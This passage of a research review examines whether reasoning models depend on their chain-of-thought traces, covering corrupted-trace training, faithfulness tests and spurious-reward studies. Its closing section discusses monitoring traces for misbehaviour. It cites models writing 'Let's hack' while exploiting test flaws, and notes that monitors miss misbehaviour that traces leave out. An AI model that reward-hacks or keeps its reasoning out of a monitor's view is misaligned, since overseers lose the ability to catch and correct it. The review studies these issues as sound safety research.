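The same reasoning suggests a hypothesis about why the maze models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. With a mixture, the best prediction combines reading the trace with ignoring it:

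P(Y | X, T) = w × P(Y | X, T, trace fits) + (1 − w) × P(Y | X)

where w is the probability that the trace belongs to the maze. An ideal model would do this easily, because a trace that starts in the wrong cell can't fit. A real one gets fewer useful examples of each method from the same 50,000 mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces help by being consistent and not by being correct, which is compatible with this. To test the hypothesis, one could give a mixed model a matching trace and then a mismatched one for the same maze, and see when its plan follows the trace.

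### How to test for dependence

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) states that if a model relies on its reasoning steps, changing a step that should matter should change the answer in a predictable way. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced several tests of this dependence in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They found that whether changing a trace changed the answer depended on the task.

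A test starts by recording the model's normal trace and answer. The researcher then leaves the question alone and changes the trace in one of four ways:

- **Truncation:** keep only the beginning and make the model answer at once.
- **Inserted error:** change a number or fact, then let the model continue or answer.
- **Replacement:** put in a trace from another problem.
- **Filler:** put in the same number of dots.

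The result is the share of answers that differ from the model's original answers, whether or not those were correct. The researcher also needs a control with the trace unchanged, because many models choose tokens partly at random and may answer differently on a second attempt.

In this invented example, two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The table shows how many of the 100 answers change.

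| Change to the trace | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2 | 2 |
| Truncated halfway | 58 | 4 |
| One number altered | 64 | 3 |
| Another problem's trace | 85 | 3 |
| Dots of the same length | 83 | 5 |
| No trace at all | 84 | 45 |

Both models are 80% accurate, but only Model A relies on the content of its trace. Giving Model B another problem's trace changes barely more answers than the control does, so almost all of its answers are decoupled. Removing the trace changes 45 answers, so Model B still needs something between the question and the answer. Testing only by removing the trace would overestimate how much Model B uses its written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses the term "scaffolding" for a similar pattern, in which the trace raises accuracy by more than 20 points but the individual steps are rarely necessary.

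A changed answer is stronger evidence of dependence if it matches the answer that the altered trace implies. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* that an answer may also change because the replaced trace is too unlike the model's training data. In the bakery problem, changing 36 rolls to 38 should change the answer from 16 to 18. If the model answers 7 instead, the alteration may only have disrupted its output.

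An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the trace. A model might read "3 × 12 = 38", correct it and still answer 16, which means it did use the trace. For this reason, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates whether a model needs its trace from whether a wrong trace constrains what the model writes next. A trace might also give the same result twice, so that removing either copy has no effect. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines one measure for whether a chain of steps is enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one, and another for whether a right answer needs a particular step.

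### Tests on models trained on irrelevant traces

Most of the studies of corrupted training didn't run these tests. Valmeekam and colleagues measured how often trace validity and answer accuracy coincided, and Bhambri and colleagues tested the same association with a chi-squared test. Puduppully and colleagues say that they did not measure whether traces faithfully record the computation behind an answer.

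Without such tests, people can cite the same results for opposite conclusions. Kambhampati and colleagues use the results to argue that traces aren't thoughts. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a trace can't be taken to explain an answer without causal tests, but it also lists training on corrupted traces as indirect evidence that models need traces to reach their answers. Both could be right if a model needs the trace's token positions but not the words in them.

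Liu and colleagues did change the traces of a model trained on irrelevant ones. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples for each of three tasks: making a string of zeros and ones alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. Each example paired a question and its correct answer with a trace from another task. They chose these tasks because a different model, Qwen3-4B, scored only 15% to 18% on them without a trace and over 90% with one.

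In the main test, they replaced the model's trace with an irrelevant one of the same length and measured how probable its original answer remained. With *p* for the original probability and *p′* for the probability after the replacement,

score = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

A score of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and a score near 1 means it made the answer much less probable. As training on irrelevant traces continued, the score fell well below the original model's, so the content of the trace mattered less, as the derivation predicts.

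This is the most direct evidence here that such training decouples answers from traces, but it has three weaknesses. The prompts told the model to write about the unrelated task in both training and testing, so a model that writes irrelevant traces unprompted might behave differently. The test also replaced one irrelevant trace with another, so it can't show whether the model would have used a relevant one. Liu and colleagues also found it hard to keep accuracy high during this training, and the stability of the answers matters less if many of them were wrong.

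A high score doesn't mean that the answer changed. If the probability of an answer falls from 99% to 90%, the score is 0.83, and if it falls from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. Yet the model would most likely keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second, so it is hard to judge from the score how much the original model depended on its traces. A count of changed answers would be easier to interpret.

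### Stripped and reordered traces

Researchers have run more of these tests on ordinary reasoning models. Chen and colleagues, who found that shuffling finished traces barely lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, also removed parts of the traces and then made each model answer immediately. The table gives some of their results for gpt-oss-120b.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and full trace | 91.3% |
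| Full trace without the question | 89.3% |
| Question and trace with all letters removed | 90.0% |
| The same, with the lines shuffled | 83.3% |
| The same, with the answer also removed | 46.7% |
| Question and random words drawn from the trace | 3.3% |
| Question alone | 4.0% |

The model still scored 83.3% when the trace had no language and its lines were in arbitrary order, but only 4.0% without a trace. Its answers therefore depended heavily on the trace, specifically on its numbers and symbols.

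Much of that 83.3% came from the answer itself, which was usually still in the trace. Deleting the answer lowered accuracy by almost 37 points, to 46.7%. That is still far above 4.0%, so the other numbers helped too. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to add up the number bases that meet a certain condition, and the trace contains "21+49 = 70". A model can still add 21 and 49 after the 70 is deleted.

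The trace in the paper's example begins by restating the whole question, so removing the original loses very little. This makes the 89.3% result without the question less surprising.

A test that lets the model write freely before answering will underestimate how much its answer depends on the trace. Without a trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0% on AIME when it had to answer immediately, but 46.3% when it could write freely, because it could work out the problem again. The effect of a trace also varied by subject. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the same model scored 78.8% with its trace and 47.0% when it had to answer immediately without one. Some of its answers there may well have been decoupled from the trace.

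Chen and colleagues also inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% on otherwise intact traces but fell from 90.9% to 86.3% when the lines were also shuffled. The model evidently doesn't just pick the most frequent answer. But this was a fairly easy test, because 123 had no connection to the calculations and the true answer was still in the trace.

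### Altered results

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) introduced errors that were much harder to notice. They changed one or more digits in the results of DeepSeek-R1 traces and left the working as it was. They then put the altered text after the question in a prompt, presented it as the model's "previous thought", and let the model reason again.

In one example, R1 correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed the second 8 in the result to a 9. R1 then wrote out a new calculation with the right two numbers in the final addition, but gave the altered total as their sum.

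Judging by the published scores, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered result every time on six word problems with one changed digit. OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. Telling the models that the previous thought was wrong and to ignore it made no difference to Kimi k1.5 or Doubao.

Cui and colleagues present this as a challenge to the claim by Li, Cao and colleagues that structure matters more than content. The two results are compatible because Li, Cao and colleagues changed the traces a model learned from, while Cui and colleagues changed text given to a trained model.

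Chen and colleagues' findings are also compatible with these. Chen and colleagues left the true answer in place and added an unrelated number, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced the true result with one that looked almost the same. In both studies, the answers usually followed the numbers the trace's calculations appeared to support.

Six word problems and some arithmetic are too few to show how often altered results mislead models in general. The text was also in the prompt, and for every model except R1 it came from another model, so the results may show how readily models follow text they are given rather than how much they rely on their own traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) avoids part of this problem by inserting text directly into the reasoning trace. The insertions also changed the outputs, but the models then gave other, irrelevant explanations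 for their answers.

### Parts of a trace that make no difference

An answer can depend on some steps of a trace but not on others. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimated how much individual steps causally affected the answer when open reasoning models solved mathematics problems. Only 6.4% of steps had an estimated effect above 0.3, and 2.3% had one above 0.7. The steps with large effects were scattered among steps with almost none.

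In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used internal activations to estimate when each of nine models had settled on an answer across seven benchmarks, then compared this with the written trace. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the answer had already settled but the trace continued as if the answer were still open. Cutting or corrupting that later text often didn't change the answer.

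A truncation test can give very different results depending on where the trace is cut. If the last third of a trace only rechecks an answer the model has already reached, removing it will suggest that the answer doesn't depend on the trace, even if changing a number in the first third would have changed everything after it.

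## Why corrupted training can work: the rival explanations

A model trained on swapped traces probably ignores their content, yet this training raised the small maze models' accuracy from 10% to 83%. There are six main explanations for results like this. The table lists the training experiments that these explanations have to account for. Where the researchers didn't train a model on answers alone, the table uses the nearest baseline.

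| Experiment | Starting weights | What the researchers corrupted | What stayed intact | Baseline | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues | Random | Whole log, taken from another maze | Log format, plan | Answer-only | 105% |
| The same, tested on DFS mazes | Pretrained | Whole log, taken from another maze | Log format, plan | Answer-only | −8% |
| iGSM word problems, Puduppully and colleagues | Random | Whole trace, taken from another problem | Format, answer | Answer-only | −48% |
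| iGSM, 15 operations | Random | Token order in the first 30% of sentences | Other sentences, answer | Answer-only | 68% |
| 3SUM, Pfau and colleagues | Random | All steps in half the examples (dots) | Written sums in the other half, answers | Answer-only | 100% |
| 3SUM, dots only | Random | All steps in every example | Answers | Answer-only | About 0% |
| CoTemp, Bhambri and colleagues | Pretrained | Relation and fact | Template, answer | Answer-only | Undefined |
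| MARCO (Qwen), Bhambri and colleagues | Pretrained | Both steps | Template, answer | Answer-only | 74% |
| Competition mathematics, Li and colleagues | Pretrained | 70% of digits | Words, order of steps | Solution-only | 74% |
| The same | Pretrained | Final answer, with the errors behind it | Most steps | Solution-only | 81% |
| The same | Pretrained | Order of all steps | The steps, written solution | Solution-only | 39% |
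| The same | Pretrained | All steps, taken from other problems | Written solution | Solution-only | −30% |
| MATH-500 (Gemma-2-2B), Chandra and colleagues | Pretrained | Final answer, with the errors behind it | Most steps | Untuned | 64% |
| The same | Pretrained | Every step and the answer | Style | Untuned | −36% |

The main conflict is between the maze and mathematics results. The small maze models kept almost all their accuracy when trained on logs from other mazes, while the mathematics student trained on steps from other problems scored five points below a model trained on written solutions alone. The obvious difference is that the mathematics student had already learned from a lot of text, while the maze models started from random weights.

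That can't be the whole answer, because the iGSM models also started from random weights and swapped traces made them worse. But the iGSM model trained only on answers already solved 87.6% of its test problems, while the small maze model trained that way solved 10%. The small maze models, where answer-only training almost completely failed, are the only clear case in the table where wholly irrelevant traces beat it.

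### Extra computation at the trace positions

A trace gives the model more positions at which to process the question before answering, whatever the trace contains. If these extra positions explain the benefit, dots should work as well as swapped traces of the same length, and longer traces should help more. The benefit should also be largest on problems whose parts the model can work on in parallel.

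The 3SUM result with mixed training data fits this explanation well. So do the results for the small maze models, since a swapped log gives them hundreds or thousands of extra positions. But the mathematics student trained on replaced steps scored lower than the one trained on solutions alone, despite writing about nine times as much. The swapped iGSM model also had extra positions and did worse than the model without them. Extra positions may make more computation possible, but the model has to learn to use them during training.

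Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested the effect of length in 25 already trained models. They had each model answer the same questions many times, then paired a shorter response with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, using copies with the numbers masked.

Matching the plans matters because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly, which makes length look harmful. In one version of Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 before matching. With matched plans, longer responses were nearly as accurate as shorter ones. Across 13 reasoning models on MATH-500, they were half a point less accurate on average. In five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, they were 1.9 points more accurate, or 3.2 points when a second judge chose the pairs.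 Models without reasoning training showed no clear gain from longer responses on MATH-500, though two of them gained 4.6 and 7.9 points on the easier GSM8K problems.

Wang and Reid also had a language model label what the extra text in the longer response did, without knowing which response was right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer response was right than when it was wrong. Checking a result was more common when the longer response was right, both in the DeepSeek family and in the other reasoning models.

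In a separate experiment on six models, padding short traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. More detailed reasoning of nearly the same length (about 139 words, against 119 for the padded traces) gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than padding. The abstract's claim that padding recovers "none" of the benefit is slightly too strong for the model that gained 4.9 points, but content clearly mattered more than length.

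These results don't rule out computation at the trace positions in the maze models. The shorter response in each pair was already a full attempt at the problem, so the comparison shows only that making a trace longer adds little. The models in this comparison had also learned from meaningful text, and a network trained on irrelevant logs might use its trace positions differently.

Two training runs would help decide between the explanations. One would replace each maze log with the same number of dots. The other would keep the swapped logs but block attention from the log's positions to the maze, so the model couldn't use those positions to process the maze. If the second model still reached about 83%, computation at those positions couldn't explain the result.

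### Knowledge learned from other problems' traces

Every A* log follows the same rules, whichever maze it comes from. To predict the log, a model has to learn that neighbouring cells differ by one in a single coordinate, that each move adds one to *g*, and that *h* measures the distance to the goal. This could help it find a route through a different maze. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that logs swapped between mazes retain "some generic domain information".

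The log also gives the model many more tokens to predict. The log of a 300-operation search has 1,500 tokens that contribute to the loss, while a plan has only a few per move. An answer-only model has to learn the grid's geometry from the mazes and plans alone.

If this explanation is right, swapped traces should help a randomly initialized network much more than one that can already work with coordinates. Compared with answer-only training, they raised accuracy on Wilson mazes by 73 points for the small, randomly initialized model and lowered it by 1.7 points for the pretrained one. The explanation also fits 3SUM, where dots worked only if the training set included written sums that taught the model what to compute. In competition mathematics, the student model already had most of the skills that the irrelevant steps could teach.

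The iGSM result is harder to explain. Traces from other problems contain plenty of correct arithmetic modulo 23, so they should have helped a network with random weights. The answer-only model saw new problems throughout training and may have learned the arithmetic without the traces. But both it and the swapped model failed on most problems with 15 operations. Perhaps both knew the rules but couldn't carry out that many steps without writing them down.

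The U-shaped curve for mixtures of correct and swapped logs doesn't fit this explanation either. A model can learn the rules of the search from both kinds of log, so learning those rules doesn't explain why a mixture does worse than either kind alone.

The cleanest control would train the model on the logs as separate texts, with no maze before them or plan after them, and on other examples containing only mazes and plans. At test time, the model would answer immediately. A score near 83% would mean that learning to predict the logs is enough, while a score near 10% would mean that the model needs a trace before the answer.

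### Abilities the model already had

A model may have learned to solve the problems during pretraining, and fine-tuning may only make it use that ability more reliably. If so, a few examples should be enough, errors in them should do little harm, and the results should depend heavily on the starting model. Yu and colleagues found that a student improved after training on problems it could already solve, which fits this explanation.

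The same thing can happen when reinforcement learning follows corrupted fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 versions of the GSM8K training data. Most versions used traces with one changed equation and carried the error through the later steps. The share of corrupted examples ranged from 10% to 100%. A test problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

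Average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.6% with correct data to 13.8% when every example was damaged. GRPO on the original questions, with rewards for correct answers, then brought average accuracy at every level of damage to within half a point of the 60.7% that followed correct fine-tuning. The worst single version was 1.8 points below it. GRPO without fine-tuning reached 35.0%, so damaged data still gave, on average, at least 98% of the benefit of fine-tuning first.

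The researchers also fine-tuned a model on as few as eight three-line examples with false sums such as "655 + 115 = 26". After GRPO, this model scored 69.3%, higher than the model first fine-tuned on full, correct traces. They conclude that a model learns the form of a response from fine-tuning and the reasoning from reinforcement learning.

Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, though. False sums are unlikely to teach arithmetic better than true ones, so the eight-point difference probably reflects variation between runs. Most of the other small sets also beat the full traces, which suggests that the small sets' advantage is real, but its size is uncertain.

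The 35.0% baseline also partly reflects formatting, because the scoring required an exact answer format and the model without fine-tuning wrote badly formatted traces. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1% of the problems, so it could evidently solve many that it didn't solve reliably, as this explanation predicts.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) corrupted the rewards and let the model write its own traces. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

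| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 earlier responses | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| The result of a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin toss gives no information about mathematics. Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, gained little from coin-toss or wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo models improved clearly only when the rewards were correct.

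Shao and colleagues looked for a useful behavior that Qwen might already have, and found that it often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the faulty rewards, about 90% or more of its responses contained code.

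This habit can account for only part of the improvement. If every response contained code, and responses with code were still right 60.9% of the time, accuracy would rise by 11.5 points, about half the gain from the coin toss. The model must also have become more accurate when it wrote code, when it didn't, or both.

A revised version of the paper explains how random rewards could strengthen a habit. GRPO clips updates, which limits how far each one can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should raise and lower a response's probability by equal amounts on average. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping removes these changes unevenly, which favours responses the model already tends to write.

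Other researchers dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes two rival accounts. One is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during earlier training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that faulty rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers instead of working them out.

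The AIME results fit this account. On the 2024 test, coin-toss and wrong-answer rewards each raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewards based on correct answers. On the 2025 test, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. These tests are small, so they provide weaker evidence than the reconstruction test.

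On the other account, the clipping effect is too small to matter, and strong enough models from other families can improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Its final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. None of these prompts contained a real problem, so the instruction must have affected which existing behaviour the training strengthened.

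These studies show that a large gain on an old benchmark can have little to do with what a model learns from the training signal, though none of them corrupted training traces. This is a concern for Li and colleagues because their student model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family and their tests include MATH-500. To check, researchers could repeat the corrupted training on several model families and test them on problems written after all the models' training data.

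Existing abilities can't explain the small maze models' results, because those models started from random weights and had no abilities to draw on. Existing abilities better explain why pretrained models tolerate errors in their training data than why irrelevant traces help.

### Correct information left in the trace

Most corrupted traces still contain correct information. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit can still be the most common one in each position. A trace with a wrong answer may have nine correct steps out of ten. If student models learn from this correct information, their accuracy should fall as corruption removes more of it, and their own traces should contain fewer errors than their training data.

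Bhambri and colleagues trained models on false facts, and the models still retrieved many correct facts, which fits the second prediction. The GSM8K experiment supports the first prediction. Changing the first equation did more harm than changing the last, as expected if an early error spreads through the rest of the trace and leaves less of it correct.

That experiment also shows that correct steps aren't enough. Correct traces followed by wrong answers did the most harm, false traces followed by wrong answers did less, and false traces followed by right answers did the least. A student trained on correct steps with wrong answers learns to contradict its own work, which seems to be worse than learning a consistent mistake.

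Words can also carry information that remains when the digits are randomized. Wang and Reid gave models short and detailed versions of the same reasoning, then replaced every number with a placeholder. On four sets of arithmetic problems, the advantage of the detailed version roughly tripled. Without numbers, a short trace contains almost no information, but a detailed one still shows which quantities to combine. Text with its numbers removed is very unusual input for a model, so the size of this effect may not apply elsewhere.

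This explanation works well for partly damaged traces, but it can't explain why training on a log from the wrong maze helps. It also doesn't fully explain the effect of shuffling, which keeps all the original steps but removes most of the gain.

A better test would change 70% of the digits to the next digit up, so that 2 becomes 3 and 9 becomes 0. The amount of damage would be the same, but the most common digit in each position would now be wrong. The researchers would keep the written solutions correct and count the correct numbers in the student's traces. If the student had been recovering the correct digits from the noise, it should do much worse in this version.

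### Errors that spread from the trace to the answer

If a model relies on its trace, mistakes in the trace can make its answer wrong. Suppose each operation in a search has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A search of 300 operations then has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing no mistakes, and a search of 900 has a 41% chance. A model that ignores its trace avoids this risk, so swapped training should do best on tasks where a model trained on correct traces often makes mistakes.

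Most of the results fit this explanation. The correct-trace model made few errors on iGSM problems within its training range, and it easily beat the model trained on swapped traces. The same is true of the pretrained model on DFS mazes. The small model trained on Searchformer-style grids wrote a valid trace in only about 40% of its responses, and there the swapped-trace model did better. The pretrained model on Drunkard mazes is an exception. Its traces were often invalid, but training on correct traces still beat training on swapped ones by 15 points.

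Valmeekam and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes with search length. They trained a model on correct logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, with equal numbers of logs in each 500-token band, then tested it on shorter and longer searches.

| Length of the correct log in tokens | Accuracy | Share of right answers with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
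| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Accuracy falls on longer searches, but a constant error rate per token does not explain the pattern. If 67.8% of searches averaging 2,250 tokens succeed, about half should succeed at 4,250 tokens and around 90% at 500. The model did much worse in both cases, so it seems to have had trouble with unfamiliar lengths, in addition to any build-up of small errors.

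Researchers could test this explanation without any new training. They could give the correct-trace model an error-free log for each test maze and have it write only the plan. If it then outperformed the swapped model, mistakes in its own logs would explain the gap. If its accuracy barely changed, the problem would be in how it gets from the log to the plan.

### Weak baselines and small tests

Corrupted traces may seem more helpful than they are because the baseline was unnecessarily weak. If so, the measured benefit should shrink when researchers use better prompts, train the baseline for longer or repeat the runs. The answer-only Qwen model, which scored 3.4% on MARCO, is probably one such baseline.

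Baselines are also a problem for experiments with faulty rewards, because part of the gain from rewarding answers at random may be accuracy that a better prompt would have given the untrained model. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes give it a high starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised evaluations. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

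The small answer-only maze model's 10% may also partly reflect how it was trained. Valmeekam and colleagues report a single learning rate and weight decay for all their small models, although training on short plans may need different settings from training on long logs. The answer-only model also had far fewer tokens to learn from. By contrast, Pfau and colleagues gave their answer-only models five times as many passes through the data.

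If training the small answer-only model for longer, with settings chosen for it, raised it to 80%, the swapped logs would only have made learning faster. That effect would still be interesting, but much of the conflict between the maze and mathematics results would be resolved. This longer training run is probably the most useful missing control, and one of the easiest to run.

Some results would still be surprising with better baselines. The swapped maze models beat the correct-trace models by more than 20 points on Searchformer-style grids in both runs, and that comparison doesn't involve the answer-only model. Small test sizes also can't easily explain the harm from replaced steps, because it appears on the larger mathematics tests too.

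### Traces as additions to the prompt

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest another way to think about traces. For a question *q*, there may be some extra text *s* that makes the model more likely to answer correctly:

P(the model solves q when given q + s) > P(the model solves q when given q)

Training would then teach the model to produce suitable added text *s* for each question *q*, written *s* = f(*q*, model), and this text needn't make sense to a person. They cite as a precedent the strings of gibberish that make models ignore their safety training. They also suggest that the added text may bring an unfamiliar problem closer to the model's training data. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly speculate that traces act as a scaffold that helps the model fit its output to the solutions.

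The inequality holds for any trace that helps, whether it is a correct calculation or a row of dots, so by itself it is not an alternative to the other explanations. The proposal becomes testable only with the further claim that the best addition depends on the question.

Supervised fine-tuning on swapped traces does not train a model to fit its trace to the question, and the swapped iGSM model wrote almost the same trace for two unrelated problems. If such a trace helps at all, it works more like a fixed prompt than like text chosen for the question.

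Reinforcement learning could change this by rewarding traces that help with a particular maze. After GRPO, the swapped model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, while the checker still found no valid traces. To test this, researchers could exchange this model's traces between mazes and have it write new plans. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the traces contain something useful about each maze in a form that the checker doesn't recognise. If accuracy stayed near 99.5%, they could use the same trace for every maze, and then replace the trace with dots.

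### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment with six training conditions could test most of these ideas. It would use Wilson mazes whose A* logs all have 300 operations, so every trace would have 1,500 tokens and its length wouldn't indicate the maze's difficulty.

| Condition | What comes between the maze and the plan |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Nothing |
| Correct | The maze's own log |
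| Swapped | Another maze's log |
| Partly corrupted | The maze's own log, with half the operations taken from another maze |
| Dots | 1,500 dots |
| Separate logs | Nothing, but the training set also contains other mazes' logs as texts of their own |

All the models would train on the same mazes and plans. The last five conditions would also use the same total number of training tokens. The answer-only models can't match that total without many more passes through the data, so they would train until their accuracy on unseen mazes stopped improving. Each condition would need its own learning-rate search.

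The explanations predict different results for the proposed experiment. The researchers would run all six conditions on a small network with random weights and on a pretrained model, then test both on several thousand new mazes. These would include DFS mazes, where the pretrained model still had room to improve after answer-only training.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Extra computation | Dots do as well as swapped logs, and both beat answers only |
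| Knowledge from other traces | Separate logs do as well as swapped logs, and dots don't |
| Existing abilities | The pretrained model does well in every condition, and the small network doesn't |
| Remaining correct information | Partly corrupted logs beat swapped logs |
| Spreading errors | Swapped logs beat correct ones, but not when the correct-trace model receives a flawless log |
| Weak baseline | Answer-only training catches up once it has enough passes and its own settings |

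Each condition needs several runs. In the original maze experiments, two runs of one kind of model differed in accuracy by 8.7 points. If that is typical, five runs per condition would detect a true difference of about 12 points 80% of the time, and would often miss smaller ones. With two starting models, this makes 60 training runs, not counting the searches for learning rates.

More than one explanation may be right. If swapped logs clearly beat both dots and separate logs, the small network probably needs both the knowledge in the logs and the extra positions before the answer. The 3SUM models needed a similar combination.

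## What follows for process supervision and readable reasoning

Developers have to decide whether to reward the steps of a trace, keep them readable or ignore them before any experiment has separated these explanations. Kambhampati and colleagues argue from the corrupted-trace results that readable traces aren't worth pursuing and that developers should ensure safety by checking outputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that traces are fragile but worth protecting, because they sometimes reveal that a model is misbehaving. The corrupted-trace results show that a model can answer accurately even when its trace is meaningless. But the case for giving up on traces depends on ordinary models ignoring them, which the results don't show.

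### The argument against readable traces

Kambhampati and colleagues reason that if models can answer correctly after irrelevant or false steps, then accuracy doesn't require a trace that means anything to a person. They accept that a trace may make sense, but think this could be an accident of learning from human text. They also expect traces to look less like human working as developers do more training that rewards only answers.

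Kambhampati and colleagues see two drawbacks to keeping traces readable. The first is lower accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so for R1, DeepSeek added a stage of supervised fine-tuning on curated English traces. Kambhampati and colleagues say that this lowered accuracy without any measured gain in validity. They give no figures, and R1 also differed from R1-Zero in its other data and filtering, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of readable English. The second drawback is that requiring language rules out traces made of arbitrary vectors instead of words, which some studies have found can raise accuracy.

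Showing users a trace can also lead them to trust wrong answers. In an experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), people who had no way to check a model's answers were more likely to accept a wrong one when they also saw the trace, or a summary of it, than when they saw the answer alone. This is a good reason not to offer traces to users as proof, and it would be even if the model had used every step, because a flawed argument can persuade people whether or not it produced the conclusion.

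Kambhampati and colleagues advise developers to optimize traces only for accurate solutions and to check the solutions themselves. They make an exception for tool calls, which outside programs must interpret and which may have irreversible effects. They think it unwise to rely on traces in safety-critical settings until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the tokens correspond to computation inside the model.

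### The argument for monitoring traces

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, instead consider traces read by a *monitor*, an automated system that flags signs of misbehaviour in a model's trace so that someone can block the action or look more closely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

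Monitoring could work for two reasons. On hard tasks, a model may be unable to succeed without writing out its reasoning, because its layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. On easier tasks, models often write out their plans anyway. Korbak and colleagues cite traces with phrases such as "Let's hack" from models that were exploiting flaws in a test.

A transformer's design guarantees that something useful passes through the trace on hard enough tasks, but not that people can read it. Korbak and colleagues expect traces to be readable because models learn from human text to use words much as people do.

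*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that traces help a monitor. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model, the researchers used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, in the model's work on coding tasks. A monitor that read the traces did much better than one that saw only the actions and outputs. This is a problem for the advice to check outputs instead, because a successful reward hack has already passed one check of the output, and a second check may find nothing wrong either.

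A trace can be useful in this way without being a full record of the model's computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and mentions it in 60 of those traces. A monitor flags those 60, and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 traces without misbehaviour. A flag then raises the probability of misbehaviour from 1% to 38% (60 out of 159), which is worth investigating. A clean trace lowers it to 0.4% (40 out of 9,841), but the monitor misses 40 of the 100 cases. Korbak and colleagues warn against treating clean traces as strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing anything.

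### Whether the evidence supports ignoring traces

The premise that a model can be accurate without meaningful traces fits the small maze models but not the iGSM models, which did worse with swapped traces than with answers alone. The maze results show only that a model can learn to do without meaningful steps. They don't show that ordinary models ignore their traces, and the tests that removed or altered those traces are evidence against that claim.

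A reasoning trace may be useful even when the model doesn't need it. If a model writes down its plan to cheat, a monitor can catch it, even if the model could have cheated without writing the plan down.

The results undermine the assumption that a model with accurate answers must have written sound steps. A developer who looked only at the swapped maze model's answers would have noticed nothing wrong. Models trained without deliberately corrupted traces have a similar problem on hard questions. According to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that as many as 51.8% of correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, had invalid traces.

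The argument from necessity also has a gap, because a model may need its trace without needing anything in it that a person can read. A trace made only of dots is enough for some models, and reinforcement learning may have taught the swapped maze model to use a code that its checker couldn't recognise.

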